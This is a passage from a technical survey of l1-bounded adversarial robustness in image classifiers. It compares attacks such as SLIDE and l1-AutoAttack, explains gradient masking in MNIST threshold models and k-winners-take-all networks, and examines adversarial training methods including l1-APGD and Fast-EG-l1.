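A weak attack also makes comparisons between defences unreliable. Kim and colleagues, like Xu and Yang, used the same l1 attack on their own classifiers and on ordinary l∞-trained ones, and reported that their methods did better. In the two papers, the ordinary classifiers scored between 52% and 58% at a radius of 12, far above what similar classifiers scored under stronger attacks.

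The practice continued after the re-test. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) modified RoCL and a similar method and measured their robustness with PGD in all three norms. It checked only the l∞ results with AutoAttack, so its l1 results come from PGD alone.

### Classifiers that made no l1 claim

Croce and Hein also tested classifiers released without an l1 figure. Their results show how much the attacks differ when no published claim is in dispute. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) and *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) each trained one against l2 attacks. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) trained one against l∞ attacks. The *Robustness* software library (Engstrom,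 Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) supplied one of each kind. The table also includes RoCL and AMOC but leaves out k-winners-take-all, an l∞ defence with heavily masked gradients.

| Classifier | Training norm | Clean | SLIDE, one run | SLIDE, ten runs | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 12 | l1-AutoAttack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | l2 | 91.1 | 48.8 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l2 | 91.5 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 26.9 | 44.2 |
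| Rice and colleagues | l2 | 89.1 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 42.9 |
| RoCL (retrained) | l∞ | 81.9 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 15.1 | 30.1 |
| Carmon and colleagues | l∞ | 90.3 | 19.7 | 13.6 | 8.3 | 21.1 |
| AMOC | l∞ | 83.8 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l∞ | 88.7 | 14.2 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 16.0 |

*Accuracy in %. The SLIDE columns are for a radius of 12.*

One run of SLIDE overestimated the robustness of every classifier in the table by at least 8 points. The largest gap was 17.8 points, for the classifier by Augustin and colleagues. The gap for the classifier by Carmon and colleagues was 11.4 points, but SLIDE's figure was more than twice the l1-AutoAttack figure.

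These errors can change what a reader concludes about training. Under l1-AutoAttack, the l2-trained classifier by Augustin and colleagues was 15.5 points behind MSD, which Maini and colleagues had trained against all three norms. Under one run of SLIDE, the difference was only 4.4 points, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that including l1 attacks in training brought little benefit.

RoCL did better than the other l∞-trained classifiers in the table, so its contrastive training may have helped somewhat against l1 attacks. The comparison can't establish this because the classifiers also differ in architecture, training data and clean accuracy. AMOC also used contrastive training, but it did no better than the classifier by Carmon and colleagues, which was trained without it.

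### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Croce and Hein repeated the tests on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but sorted into 100 classes. For each dataset, they used one classifier trained against l2 attacks and one trained against l∞ attacks.

| Dataset and radius | Training norm | Clean | SLIDE, one run | Boundary attack, ten runs | Older attacks combined | l1-AutoAttack |
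|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ε = 12 | l2 | 58.7 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 12 | l∞ | 54.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet, ε = 60 | l2 | 56.6 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet, ε = 60 | l∞ | 61.9 | 11.5 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

Accuracy under one run of SLIDE was 2.9 to 7.1 points higher here than under l1-AutoAttack, a smaller gap than for any of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the previous table. The gap is smaller partly because a classifier with 55% clean accuracy that scores 6% under SLIDE has at most 6 points left to lose, though l1-AutoAttack still roughly halved that score. Croce and Hein also tuned SLIDE for ImageNet, reducing the share of channels changed per step from 1% to 0.1%, which probably made it a stronger attack.

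The older attacks were stronger than l1-AutoAttack on two of the four classifiers, by 0.2 points each time, or two images in 1,000. They take a lot of computing time on ImageNet. At the measured speeds, ten runs of the boundary attack on 1,000 images would take about ten hours, while ten runs of l1-APGD, at 254 seconds each, would take about 42 minutes.

The 40.5% on ImageNet doesn't mean that l2 training protects large images better than small ones. The radius is five times as large as on CIFAR-10, but an ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many channels, so the budget per channel is about a tenth as large. The two classifiers also come from separate training runs, each with its own settings.

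### How much protection carries over

The fairest comparisons between l2 and l∞ training use two classifiers with the same architecture and the same source. All three such pairs in the re-tests favour l2 training by a wide margin:

- On CIFAR-10, the l2-trained classifier by Engstrom and colleagues had 26.9% l1 robust accuracy, while their l∞-trained one had 4.9%.
- On CIFAR-100, the figures for the pair by Rice and colleagues were 12.1% and 3.1%.
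- On ImageNet, another pair by Engstrom and colleagues had 40.5% and 4.4%.

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12, l2-trained classifiers kept 24% to 31% l1 robust accuracy, about a third of their accuracy without an attack. The l∞-trained classifiers kept 5% to 15%. Both ranges are well below the 46.5% to 51.9% that classifiers trained against all three norms kept under l1-AutoAttack. Training against l2 attacks therefore gives partial l1 protection at this radius, while l∞ training gives very little.

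## Classifiers whose gradients mislead the attack

In the re-tests so far, a stronger gradient attack found most of the adversarial examples that weaker ones had missed. A stronger gradient attack helps only if the gradient shows which changes will raise the loss. In some classifiers the gradient gives very little of this information, either as a side effect of training or by design. On these classifiers, l1-APGD can do worse than SLIDE, and an attack that doesn't use gradients can beat both.

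### Thresholds in MNIST classifiers

An MNIST image has 784 channels, one for each of its 28 × 28 grey pixels. Most pixels are completely black, and most of the others are completely white. Mądry and colleagues trained the best-known robust classifier for these images against l∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3. Under that limit, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3 and reduce a white one from 1 to no lower than 0.7. A classifier that ignores changes within those two ranges therefore resists most of these attacks.

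Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification produces gradients that mislead the attack. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), an ordinary network with rounded inputs is about as robust as the model by Mądry and colleagues. Schott and colleagues found a larger difference at the 0.3 limit, where a rounding network had 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 88%. However, the median size of the smallest successful perturbation was 0.34 for both.

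Tramèr and Boneh found that adversarial training had taught the network something close to rounding. Nearly all the filters in its first layer have very small weights. The three exceptions each have a single large weight, so they respond to one pixel at a time:

$$h(x) = \max\{0,\ \alpha\,(x - 0.3)\} \quad \text{or} \quad h(x) = \max\{0,\ \alpha\,(x - 0.7)\},$$

where $x$ is the pixel value and $\alpha$ a positive constant (0.6 and 1.34 for the two filters with the lower threshold, 0.86 for the third).

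Under an l1 limit of 10, an attacker can turn ten black pixels white or raise 33 just past 0.3. Either choice switches on filters that an l∞ attacker can't. But the slope of $h$ is zero from black up to the threshold, so the gradient at the original image reflects only the small-weight filters, and SLIDE ranks pixels with no information about which thresholds are worth crossing. An l∞ attack doesn't have this problem because it stays in the region where almost no filter switches on or off.

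Other researchers had blamed the model's unusually small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that this wouldn't explain why gradient attacks seem to work well under the l∞ limit. They also plotted the loss around individual images, in the plane containing both a PGD perturbation and a successful gradient-free one. The loss was flat with sudden steps, and the successful perturbation was perpendicular to the PGD one.

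The effect on l1 figures is large. Tramèr and Boneh tested MNIST classifiers on 1,000 images at a radius of 10, and gave SLIDE 100 steps and 40 restarts:

| Trained against | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack | All l1 attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 13.0 | 72.1 | 12.4 |
| l∞ | 66.9 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| l1 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| All three norms (AVG) | 66.3 | 68.6 | 53.9 |
| All three norms (MAX) | 72.1 | 69.6 | 62.6 |

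*Robust accuracy in %. The combined figures also include EAD.*

l∞ training does not improve l1 robust accuracy under the combined attacks, although it raises accuracy under SLIDE alone from 13.0% to 66.9%. Nearly all of the difference between the SLIDE and combined results comes from the Pointwise Attack, which turns pixels completely black or white and so jumps over the thresholds.

Tramèr and Boneh report that training against several norms also produced thresholds. On the AVG classifier, SLIDE and the Pointwise Attack gave almost the same accuracy but broke different images, so accuracy against the two combined was more than 12 points lower than against SLIDE alone. The AVG classifier that Maini and colleagues trained for MNIST had a similar weakness. Their MSD method kept 58.4% accuracy against attacks in all three norms (radii 0.3, 2.0 and 10), compared with at most 42.1% for the earlier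 methods, though these figures don't isolate l1 robustness.

Schott and colleagues had already found the problem in the original model by Mądry and colleagues, using l2 and l0 attacks. At an l2 radius of 1.5, the model had 88% accuracy against an l2 version of PGD but 37% against the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack is an earlier method that, unlike the gradient-based boundary attack of the previous sections, doesn't use gradients. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median l2 distance to an adversarial example above 5, while the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4.

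Schott and colleagues also replaced the model's gradients with numerical estimates, made by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. Accuracy under PGD was still 88%. The loss itself is flat near these images, so estimating its gradient from small changes doesn't help the attack. A black-box attack that estimates gradients can therefore fail on the same model as a white-box attack.

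Their l0 results also bound the model's l1 robustness, since changing 12 pixels moves an image by an l1 distance of at most 12. Ten runs of the Pointwise Attack with a limit of 12 pixels reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, and the median number of pixels needed was four. Its l1 robust accuracy on those images is therefore 0% at a radius of 12 and at most about 50% at a radius of 4. An ordinary network did better in the same test, with 19% accuracy and a median of nine pixels.

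An attacker can also avoid a model's gradients with a transfer attack, which means attacking a different model and hoping that the adversarial examples work on the target. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) ran EAD on three undefended networks together and tested the resulting examples on the model by Mądry and colleagues, using 1,000 test images. They varied how far the wrong label's score had to exceed the others on the undefended networks. With a required lead of 10, 39.9% of the examples fooled the target, and the successful ones had an average l1 norm of 19.2. With a lead of 30, 94.5% succeeded, with an average l1 norm of 34.3. Transferred l∞ PGD examples succeeded 99.9% of the time, but with an average l1 norm of 270.5.

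Sharma and Chen wanted to show that the l∞ norm is a poor measure of how visible a change is, and they didn't attack the target directly. Their results show that the model has adversarial examples with modest l1 norms, but they don't show how far gradient attacks overestimate its robustness. The averages also can't be converted into robust accuracy at a radius of 10. The Pointwise Attack gives better evidence for that.

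The thresholds seem to depend on MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. Tramèr and Boneh found nothing similar on CIFAR-10, where intermediate values are common. Their l∞-trained classifier there had 19.4% accuracy against SLIDE at an l1 radius of 7.84, and 52.7% against the Pointwise Attack.

### k-winners-take-all

The MNIST classifiers acquired their misleading gradients by accident. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, built a network that has them by design. They replaced its activation function, the operation that a network applies to the values a layer produces. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and keeps the others. k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, compares all the values in a layer and keeps only the $k$ largest:

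$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces the values (0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10) and $k$ is 2. The output is (0.90, 0.51, 0, 0). If the second value falls by 0.02, the third value overtakes it, and the output becomes (0.90, 0, 0.50, 0). This change of 0.02 in one value changes two outputs by about 0.5 each, whereas with ReLU it would change one output by 0.02.

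As long as the same values win, the activation passes them on unchanged and the gradient is accurate. But the gradient doesn't account for a change in the winners. A layer in a real network has thousands of values, many of them nearly tied, so even a short step in the image can change the winners in several layers. The gradient before the step is then a poor predictor of the loss after it, and the attack doesn't make progress by repeating steps.

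Xiao and colleagues argued that these jumps hinder attacks but have little effect on training. In all their white-box tests, k-WTA networks were more robust than ordinary ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the method because, if the defense had worked, it would have contradicted earlier work by Athalye and colleagues, who treated this kind of masking as a fundamental flaw.

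Croce and Hein's l1 tests included an l∞ defence of this type, which had 79.4% clean accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table lists its robust accuracy at a radius of 12 under the same short and long runs as before (nine restarts for FAB).

| Attack | Uses gradients | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | yes | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| ALMA | yes | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| Boundary attack | yes | 72.6 | 59.3 |
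| EAD | yes | 44.9 | 34.4 |
| l1-APGD | yes | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Pointwise Attack | no | 36.2 | – |
| SLIDE | yes | 33.3 | 22.5 |
| l1-Square Attack | no | 20.2 | – |
| Five older attacks combined | both | – | 20.2 |
| **l1-AutoAttack** | both | – | 16.9 |

A short run of FAB made the classifier misclassify five of the 794 images it initially got right, while l1-Square Attack made it misclassify 592. Of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, it is the most robust under a short run of FAB, ALMA or the boundary attack, ahead of all those trained against l1 attacks, but it ranks eighth under l1-AutoAttack.

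This is the only one of the 12 classifiers on which l1-APGD is weaker than SLIDE. Croce and Hein attribute the poor white-box results to masked gradients but don't explain why SLIDE does better. Their tests of SLIDE's settings may help explain why, since this was the only classifier on which SLIDE did best with just three channels per step. With three channels, each one moves by a full unit, from black to white or the reverse. Such steps may work because they are effectively guesses about which channels to flip, which don't require an accurate gradient. l1-APGD starts with much smaller changes and adapts its steps to the best image so far. When the loss is this jagged, that image may have a high loss only by chance, which would make it a poor basis for choosing later steps.

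More computation helped some attacks but not others. With ten times as many iterations, ALMA's figure rose from 74.5% to 75.0%. Croce and Hein also changed one of ALMA's settings for the longer run, which could explain the small rise, but on every other classifier the longer run lowered ALMA's figure by at least 3.6 points. ALMA adjusts its perturbation gradually, so extra iterations don't help when the gradients are misleading.

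Restarts were much more useful. They lowered robust accuracy under SLIDE by 10.8 points, compared with at most 7.3 on any other classifier. For l1-APGD, ten runs with two losses lowered it by 14.2 points, compared with at most 6.0 on the others. Each restart begins in a different region, with different gradients, which gives the attack another chance at a lucky jump. If this explains the drops, further restarts would probably break more images, and 16.9% is a less reliable estimate than l1-AutoAttack gives for an ordinary classifier.

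### Black-box attacks compared

Since white-box attacks can fail this badly, an l1 evaluation also needs a good attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Croce and Hein compared three such attacks at a radius of 12: ZO-ADMM, the Pointwise Attack, and their own l1-Square Attack. For comparison, they included a single run of l1-APGD, a gradient attack, on the same classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean | ZO-ADMM | Pointwise Attack | l1-Square Attack | l1-APGD, one run |
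|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with l1-APGD | 87.1 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 81.3 | 77.4 | 68.4 | 50.4 |
| MSD | 82.1 | 77.5 | 72.7 | 63.5 | 49.7 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Augustin and colleagues, l2 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 37.1 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, l2 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 71.7 | 52.7 | 30.2 |
| Rice and colleagues, l2 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 70.5 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
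| RoCL (retrained), l∞ | 81.9 | 67.8 | 54.9 | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Carmon and colleagues, l∞ | 90.3 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 34.5 | 13.1 |
| AMOC, l∞ | 83.8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 32.0 | 10.9 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, l∞ | 88.7 | 69.3 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| k-WTA, l∞ | 79.4 | 78.5 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 41.4 |

ZO-ADMM removed 14 to 26 points of accuracy from the four ordinary l∞-trained classifiers, but less than 5 points from any classifier trained against l1 or l2 attacks, and only 0.9 points from k-WTA. Anyone using it as their only black-box attack would have found nothing wrong with k-WTA. The comparison may slightly understate ZO-ADMM's strength, because Croce and Hein used their own adaptation of it, although they tuned its parameters.

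The Pointwise Attack, the usual black-box attack in earlier l1 evaluations, would have revealed k-WTA's gradient masking, since it left 36.2% accuracy, less than one run of l1-APGD did. But it is so weak on ordinary classifiers that it would beat a gradient attack only if masking were severe. l1-Square Attack is a more sensitive test, though it too left 8 to 23 points more accuracy than one run of l1-APGD on the other 11 classifiers. A gradient attack could therefore overestimate robustness by ten points or more and still look stronger than l1-Square Attack.

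### Signs a reader can check

If a paper reports several attacks, a reader can look for signs of masking without running any code. The figures from Croce and Hein show roughly what is normal on CIFAR-10.

| Check (in percentage points) | k-WTA | Other 11 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| l1-Square Attack's figure minus that of the best gradient attack, one run | −13.1 | 8.1 to 23.2 |
| Gap between the strongest and weakest of six gradient attacks, one run | 45.6 | 3.4 to 18.1 |
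| Drop in ALMA's figure with ten times as many iterations | −0.5 | 3.6 to 12.8 |
| Drop in ALMA's figure when the radius rises from 8 to 12 | 0.3 | 9.0 to 20.2 |

The clearest sign is a negative value in the first row. Wide disagreement is weaker evidence, because a badly chosen setting can also cause it, as probably happened with EAD in the tests by Madaan and colleagues. In the last two rows, the attack gains almost nothing from more computation or a larger budget. At least one of these should normally help an attack that is working.

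Agreement between gradient attacks doesn't rule out gradient masking. On their l∞-trained MNIST classifier, Tramèr and Boneh measured 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 78.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, at an l2 radius of 2. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 14.0%. The two gradient attacks gave similar results because the thresholds masked the gradients that both rely on.

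Overall figures can also hide masking that affects only some images, as with the AVG classifier on MNIST. It is more informative to count the images that only a gradient-free attack broke, or at least to compare the combined figure with that of the best single attack. On the l1-trained MNIST classifier, combining all the attacks broke one image in 1,000 that SLIDE had not, compared with 124 on the AVG classifier.

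A paper that reports one l1 attack at one radius allows none of these checks, but its authors could run another by raising the radius to half the number of channels, which is 1,536 on CIFAR-10. No channel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an attacker with that radius can turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier must then give every image the same label, and since CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If accuracy under the attack is much higher than that, the attack is failing.

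## Classifiers trained against l1 attacks alone

Until 2021, training a classifier against l1 attacks alone mostly failed to make it resist them, and the highest published l1 robustness figures came from training against several norms. But the most l1-robust classifier in Croce and Hein's tests is one they trained on l1 attacks alone. It differs from the earlier classifiers that failed mainly in the attack that generated its training images.

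### How training can favour a failing attack

A weak attack used only for testing overstates a classifier's robustness but doesn't change the classifier. In adversarial training, the same attack also generates the training images, so its failures affect the classifier itself.

Write $A_\theta(x)$ for the image that the training attack returns when the classifier has parameters $\theta$. The loss on that image is the worst loss in $S$ minus whatever the attack failed to find:

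$$L(\theta; A_\theta(x), y) \;=\; \max_{z \in S} L(\theta; z, y) \;-\; g_\theta(x), \qquad g_\theta(x) \ge 0 .$$

Training can lower the left-hand side either by reducing the worst loss, which makes the classifier more robust, or by increasing the shortfall $g_\theta(x)$, which only makes the attack less effective. Suppose the worst loss for an image is 2.0 and the attack finds a loss of 1.5. One update might cut the worst loss to 1.2 and leave the shortfall at 0.5, while another might leave the worst loss at 2.0 and raise the shortfall to 1.3. Both reduce the training loss to 0.7, so training does not favor the first update.

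If researchers then test the classifier with the same attack, they measure the left-hand side again on new images. The figure looks equally good in both cases. A stronger attack leaves less room for the shortfall to grow during training and exposes it in testing.

Tramèr and Boneh warned in 2019 that training on weak attacks gives no robustness, and that adversarial training needs an attack that is both strong and efficient. Under an l1 limit, the attacks fast enough for training turned out to be the much weaker ones.

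### Three failures

Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against their l1 version of PGD alone, and its robust accuracy was below 8% at a radius of 12. According to Croce and Hein, Maini and colleagues reported severe gradient masking.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) also trained a classifier on l1 attacks alone in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, a paper about resisting several norms at once. The result was similar. Croce and Hein report that the gradient-based boundary attack more than halved the robust accuracy that l1 PGD had measured on this classifier, so PGD had missed successful attacks on more than half of the images it counted as robust.

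Croce and Hein then tracked the failure during training. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12 for 30 passes through the data, using ten steps of SLIDE with its default of 31 channels per step. As it trained, they measured its robust accuracy under the same ten-step SLIDE and under 100 iterations of l1-APGD. At first the classifier resisted both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under l1-APGD dropped to nearly 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. If the batch size was the common 128 images, this happened about ten passes into training.

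This is catastrophic overfitting, which a test set doesn't help to detect. In ordinary overfitting, a model does worse on new images than on its training images. This classifier had overfitted to the attack, so its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high on both training and test images.

The classifier's collapse is more surprising because SLIDE takes ten gradient steps, while the known cases came from l∞ training with a single step. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) had shown that single-step training can work as well as training with PGD, with much less computation, if the step begins from a random point.

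Research on single-step training suggests how a collapse might reinforce itself. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) studied training images that an attack had altered without misleading the classifier. In the terms used above, these images have a large shortfall. Training on them distorts the boundary between labels, which produces more of them. Lin links them closely to the onset of catastrophic overfitting and reports that suppressing them can prevent it. Lin's experiments concern single-step attacks, so they are only suggestive about a ten-step l1 attack.

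### Too uniform or too sparse?

Croce and Hein suspect that the failures come from training images that all have a similar number of changed channels, whereas l1-APGD varies this number between images and steps. They call this their "current hypothesis", say that they have no final explanation, and leave how l1-APGD avoids the failure to future work.

Croce and Hein also found a partial remedy. When they let SLIDE change 5% of the channels at each step (about 154 channels) instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed. But the resulting classifier had only around 50% robust accuracy, which they attributed to a weaker training attack. In their tests on finished classifiers, SLIDE was usually less effective when it changed more than 1% of the channels, so the setting that usually worked better for testing was the one that made training collapse.

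This remedy doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. SLIDE with 154 channels is as rigid as SLIDE with 31, so if uniformity were the whole problem, we would expect both to fail. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer a slightly different explanation that fits the remedy better. They attribute the failure to coordinate descent, their name for steps like SLIDE's, which move only the $K$ channels with the largest gradients. Such steps strongly favour sparse perturbations, which change few channels. The classifier may then overfit to these and become vulnerable to relatively dense ones.

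The l1-only training runs on CIFAR-10 line up fairly well with that diagnosis:

| Training attack | Channels changed per step | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 5 to 20, at random | 50 | under 8% |
| SLIDE, default | 31 | 10 | near 0% |
| SLIDE, 5% of channels | 154 | 10 | about 50% |
| l1-APGD | 154 at first, then adapted | 10 | 59.7% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 15 to 614, at random | 20 | 66.6%, at a radius of 7.84 |

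*The radius is 12 unless stated.*

The attack by Maini and colleagues varies the number of channels, but only within a narrow and very sparse range, and using 50 steps did not prevent their classifier from failing. The three runs that worked all used steps that could change 150 channels or more. l1-APGD, the attack that exposed the collapse under SLIDE, begins a test by changing 614 channels at a time, which also suggests that density matters. Density and uniformity probably both matter, but the runs differ in network, schedule and test attack, and nobody has varied density and uniformity separately in one experiment.

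The last row also suggests that l1-only training didn't always fail before 2021. That classifier was trained and tested with the same attack, SLIDE, which is a reason to distrust its result. But EAD, which works quite differently, came within two points of SLIDE, so the classifier hadn't collapsed. Croce and Hein acknowledge that randomising the number of channels was an earlier remedy, but they kept the usual ten steps and had the attack set the number of channels.

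### Training with l1-APGD

Croce and Hein trained their own classifier with the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, using l1-APGD as the attack. They ran the single-radius version of l1-APGD for ten steps per image, starting with 5% of the channels instead of the 20% used in testing. The network was a ResNet-18 with softplus activations, which are a smooth version of ReLU. They trained it for 100 passes through the data.

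The attack adjusts its settings every 4% of the iterations, rounded up, so with ten iterations it adjusts them after every step. The first step changes 154 channels by 0.078 each. If all these changes keep the channels between 0 and 1, the best image so far differs from the original in 154 channels, and the next step changes 103 channels by 0.117 each. The sequence would be different for an image with many channels already at 0 or 1.

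The resulting classifier has 87.1% accuracy on clean images. In a 30-pass comparison with the SLIDE run, training with l1-APGD showed no collapse, and accuracy under 100 iterations of l1-APGD stayed high throughout. The finished classifier also held up against attacks that had played no part in its training:

| Robust accuracy (%) | ε = 8, long runs | ε = 12, long runs | ε = 16, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
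| SLIDE | 72.9 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| EAD | 71.6 | 63.3 | 55.2 |
| ALMA | 71.8 | 61.4 | 55.3 |
| Boundary attack | 70.6 | 59.9 | 52.7 |
| l1-APGD | 70.6 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| Five older attacks combined | 70.6 | 59.7 | – |
| **l1-AutoAttack** | 70.6 | 60.3 | – |

At a radius of 12, the classifier's lowest robust accuracy is 7.9 points above that of the next-best classifier, by Madaan and colleagues. The lead is 10.0 points at a radius of 8 and, under a single run of l1-APGD, 5.0 points at 16. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also 5.1 points higher, so it did not trade that accuracy for robustness. Part of the lead may reflect an easier task, since Madaan and colleagues also trained their classifier to resist l∞ and l2 attacks.

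The result reflects the choice of training attack more than l1 training in general. Training with SLIDE and with l1-APGD used the same dataset, the same radius and ten attack steps per image. Under a strong attack, accuracy was near 0% for the classifier trained with SLIDE and about 60% for the one trained with l1-APGD.

The classifier was trained on images generated by l1-APGD, so it should resist that attack somewhat better than others. l1-AutoAttack relies heavily on l1-APGD and would therefore slightly overestimate the classifier's robustness. This was the only one of the 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers on which a single older attack beat the full l1-AutoAttack at a radius of 12. The boundary attack left 59.9% of images correctly classified, and l1-AutoAttack left 60.3%. The five older attacks together left 59.7%, so they fooled the classifier on at least six images in 1,000 that l1-AutoAttack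 had missed. Croce and Hein consider slight overfitting to l1-APGD the likely reason.

A difference of six images is weak evidence, since the older attacks beat l1-AutoAttack by seven on AMOC, which was not trained with l1-APGD. The effect of repeated runs is better evidence. Going from one run of l1-APGD to ten runs with two losses lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 to 3.6 points on the three classifiers trained against several norms, but by only 1.0 point on the classifier trained with l1-APGD. Ten restarts of the boundary attack lowered that classifier's robust accuracy by 2.5 points, not much less than the 3.0 to 3.3 points on the other three. So l1-APGD in particular gains little from further attempts on this classifier, as would be expected if the classifier had overfit to that attack.

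The effect is small in any case. At a radius of 8, accuracy was 70.6% under the boundary attack, the older attacks combined, and l1-AutoAttack. A classifier that resisted only its training attack would have had almost zero accuracy under the others.

### One step per image

Ten attack steps per image make training several times as expensive as ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues wanted an l1 method that takes one step and still doesn't collapse. Since they blamed coordinate descent, they removed it. Their method, Fast-EG-l1, moves every channel in proportion to its gradient, as an l2 attack would, and only then applies the l1 limit:

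$$\Delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\Delta + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}\right), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}, \quad \varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 2\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the perturbation and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the l1 ball. "EG" stands for Euclidean geometry, which refers to the l2 norm in the step.

For example, let the gradient over four channels be $(4, 2, 2, 1)$, whose l2 norm is 5, and let the step length and the training radius both be 1. Coordinate descent with $K = 1$ gives the perturbation $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The Fast-EG-l1 step gives $(0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, whose entries sum to 1.8. The projection subtracts 0.2 from each entry and leaves $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0)$. Both perturbations have l1 norm 1, but the Fast-EG-l1 perturbation changes three channels instead of one.

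On a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation is much denser than any that SLIDE produces in one step. At a radius of 12, the step has an l2 length of 3.46. If the gradient entries were normally distributed, the projection onto a ball of radius 24 would leave about 770 of the 3,072 channels changed, by 0.03 on average. Real gradients are usually more uneven, so the true number is probably lower but should still be far above 31.

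Training at twice the test radius looks odd, and Jiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. All the figures are for a test radius of 12:

| Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70 | 38.15 |
| 18 | 78.35 | 48.85 |
| 24 | 76.14 | 50.27 |
| 30 | 72.77 | 49.63 |
| 36 | 70.05 | 48.10 |

Training at the test radius lowers robust accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by more than 6 compared with training at 24. Above 18, the exact radius has little effect on robustness. Density is again one plausible reason for the gap, since on the bell-curve assumption, projecting the same step onto a ball of radius 12 would leave only about 430 channels changed. A larger radius also partly compensates for the weakness of a single step.

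Jiang and colleagues compared Fast-EG-l1 with six other fast training methods and with training on l1-APGD, which they call AutoPGD. They tested every classifier with AutoAttack instead of the attack used to train it, so a collapsed classifier would be detected.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ε = 12 | CIFAR-100, ε = 6 | ImageNet-100, ε = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 55.77% in 2.58 h | 42.18% in 2.58 h | – |
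| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% in 0.67 h | 38.03% in 0.67 h | 46.74% in 22.11 h |
| NuAT | 48.35% in 1.01 h | 36.46% in 1.05 h | 45.82% in 29.18 h |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% in 0.76 h | 33.23% in 0.71 h | 36.64% in 22.12 h |

*Robust accuracy and training time. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.*

NuAT was the strongest of the six other methods on all three datasets. Fast-EG-l1 beat it by a modest 0.9 to 1.9 points and took about two thirds to three quarters as long. The gain was larger over FGSM-RS, the single step from a random starting point that had worked for l∞. FGSM-RS took about as long as Fast-EG-l1 and did 14 points worse on CIFAR-10.

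l1-APGD remains the better choice for anyone with enough compute to run it. Fast-EG-l1 scores 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points lower on CIFAR-100, though it trains nearly four times as fast. That speed matters more on a larger dataset. If l1-APGD were also 3.9 times slower on ImageNet-100, it would need about 85 hours, which may be why the comparison has no entry for it. Jiang and colleagues claim the best and most stable robustness only among methods that need similar amounts of compute. They add that Fast-EG-l1 needs no extra memory and has no additional settings to tune, since the step length and the training radius both follow from $\varepsilon$.

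The first row of the table also shows how much results depend on the details of training. Croce and Hein and Jiang and colleagues each trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 against l1-APGD at a radius of 12, but Croce and Hein's scored 60.3% and Jiang and colleagues' scored 55.77%. The training schedule is a likely cause. This gap of about 4.5 points between two runs of the same method is more than twice Fast-EG-l1's lead over NuAT.

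### The same failure under an l0 limit

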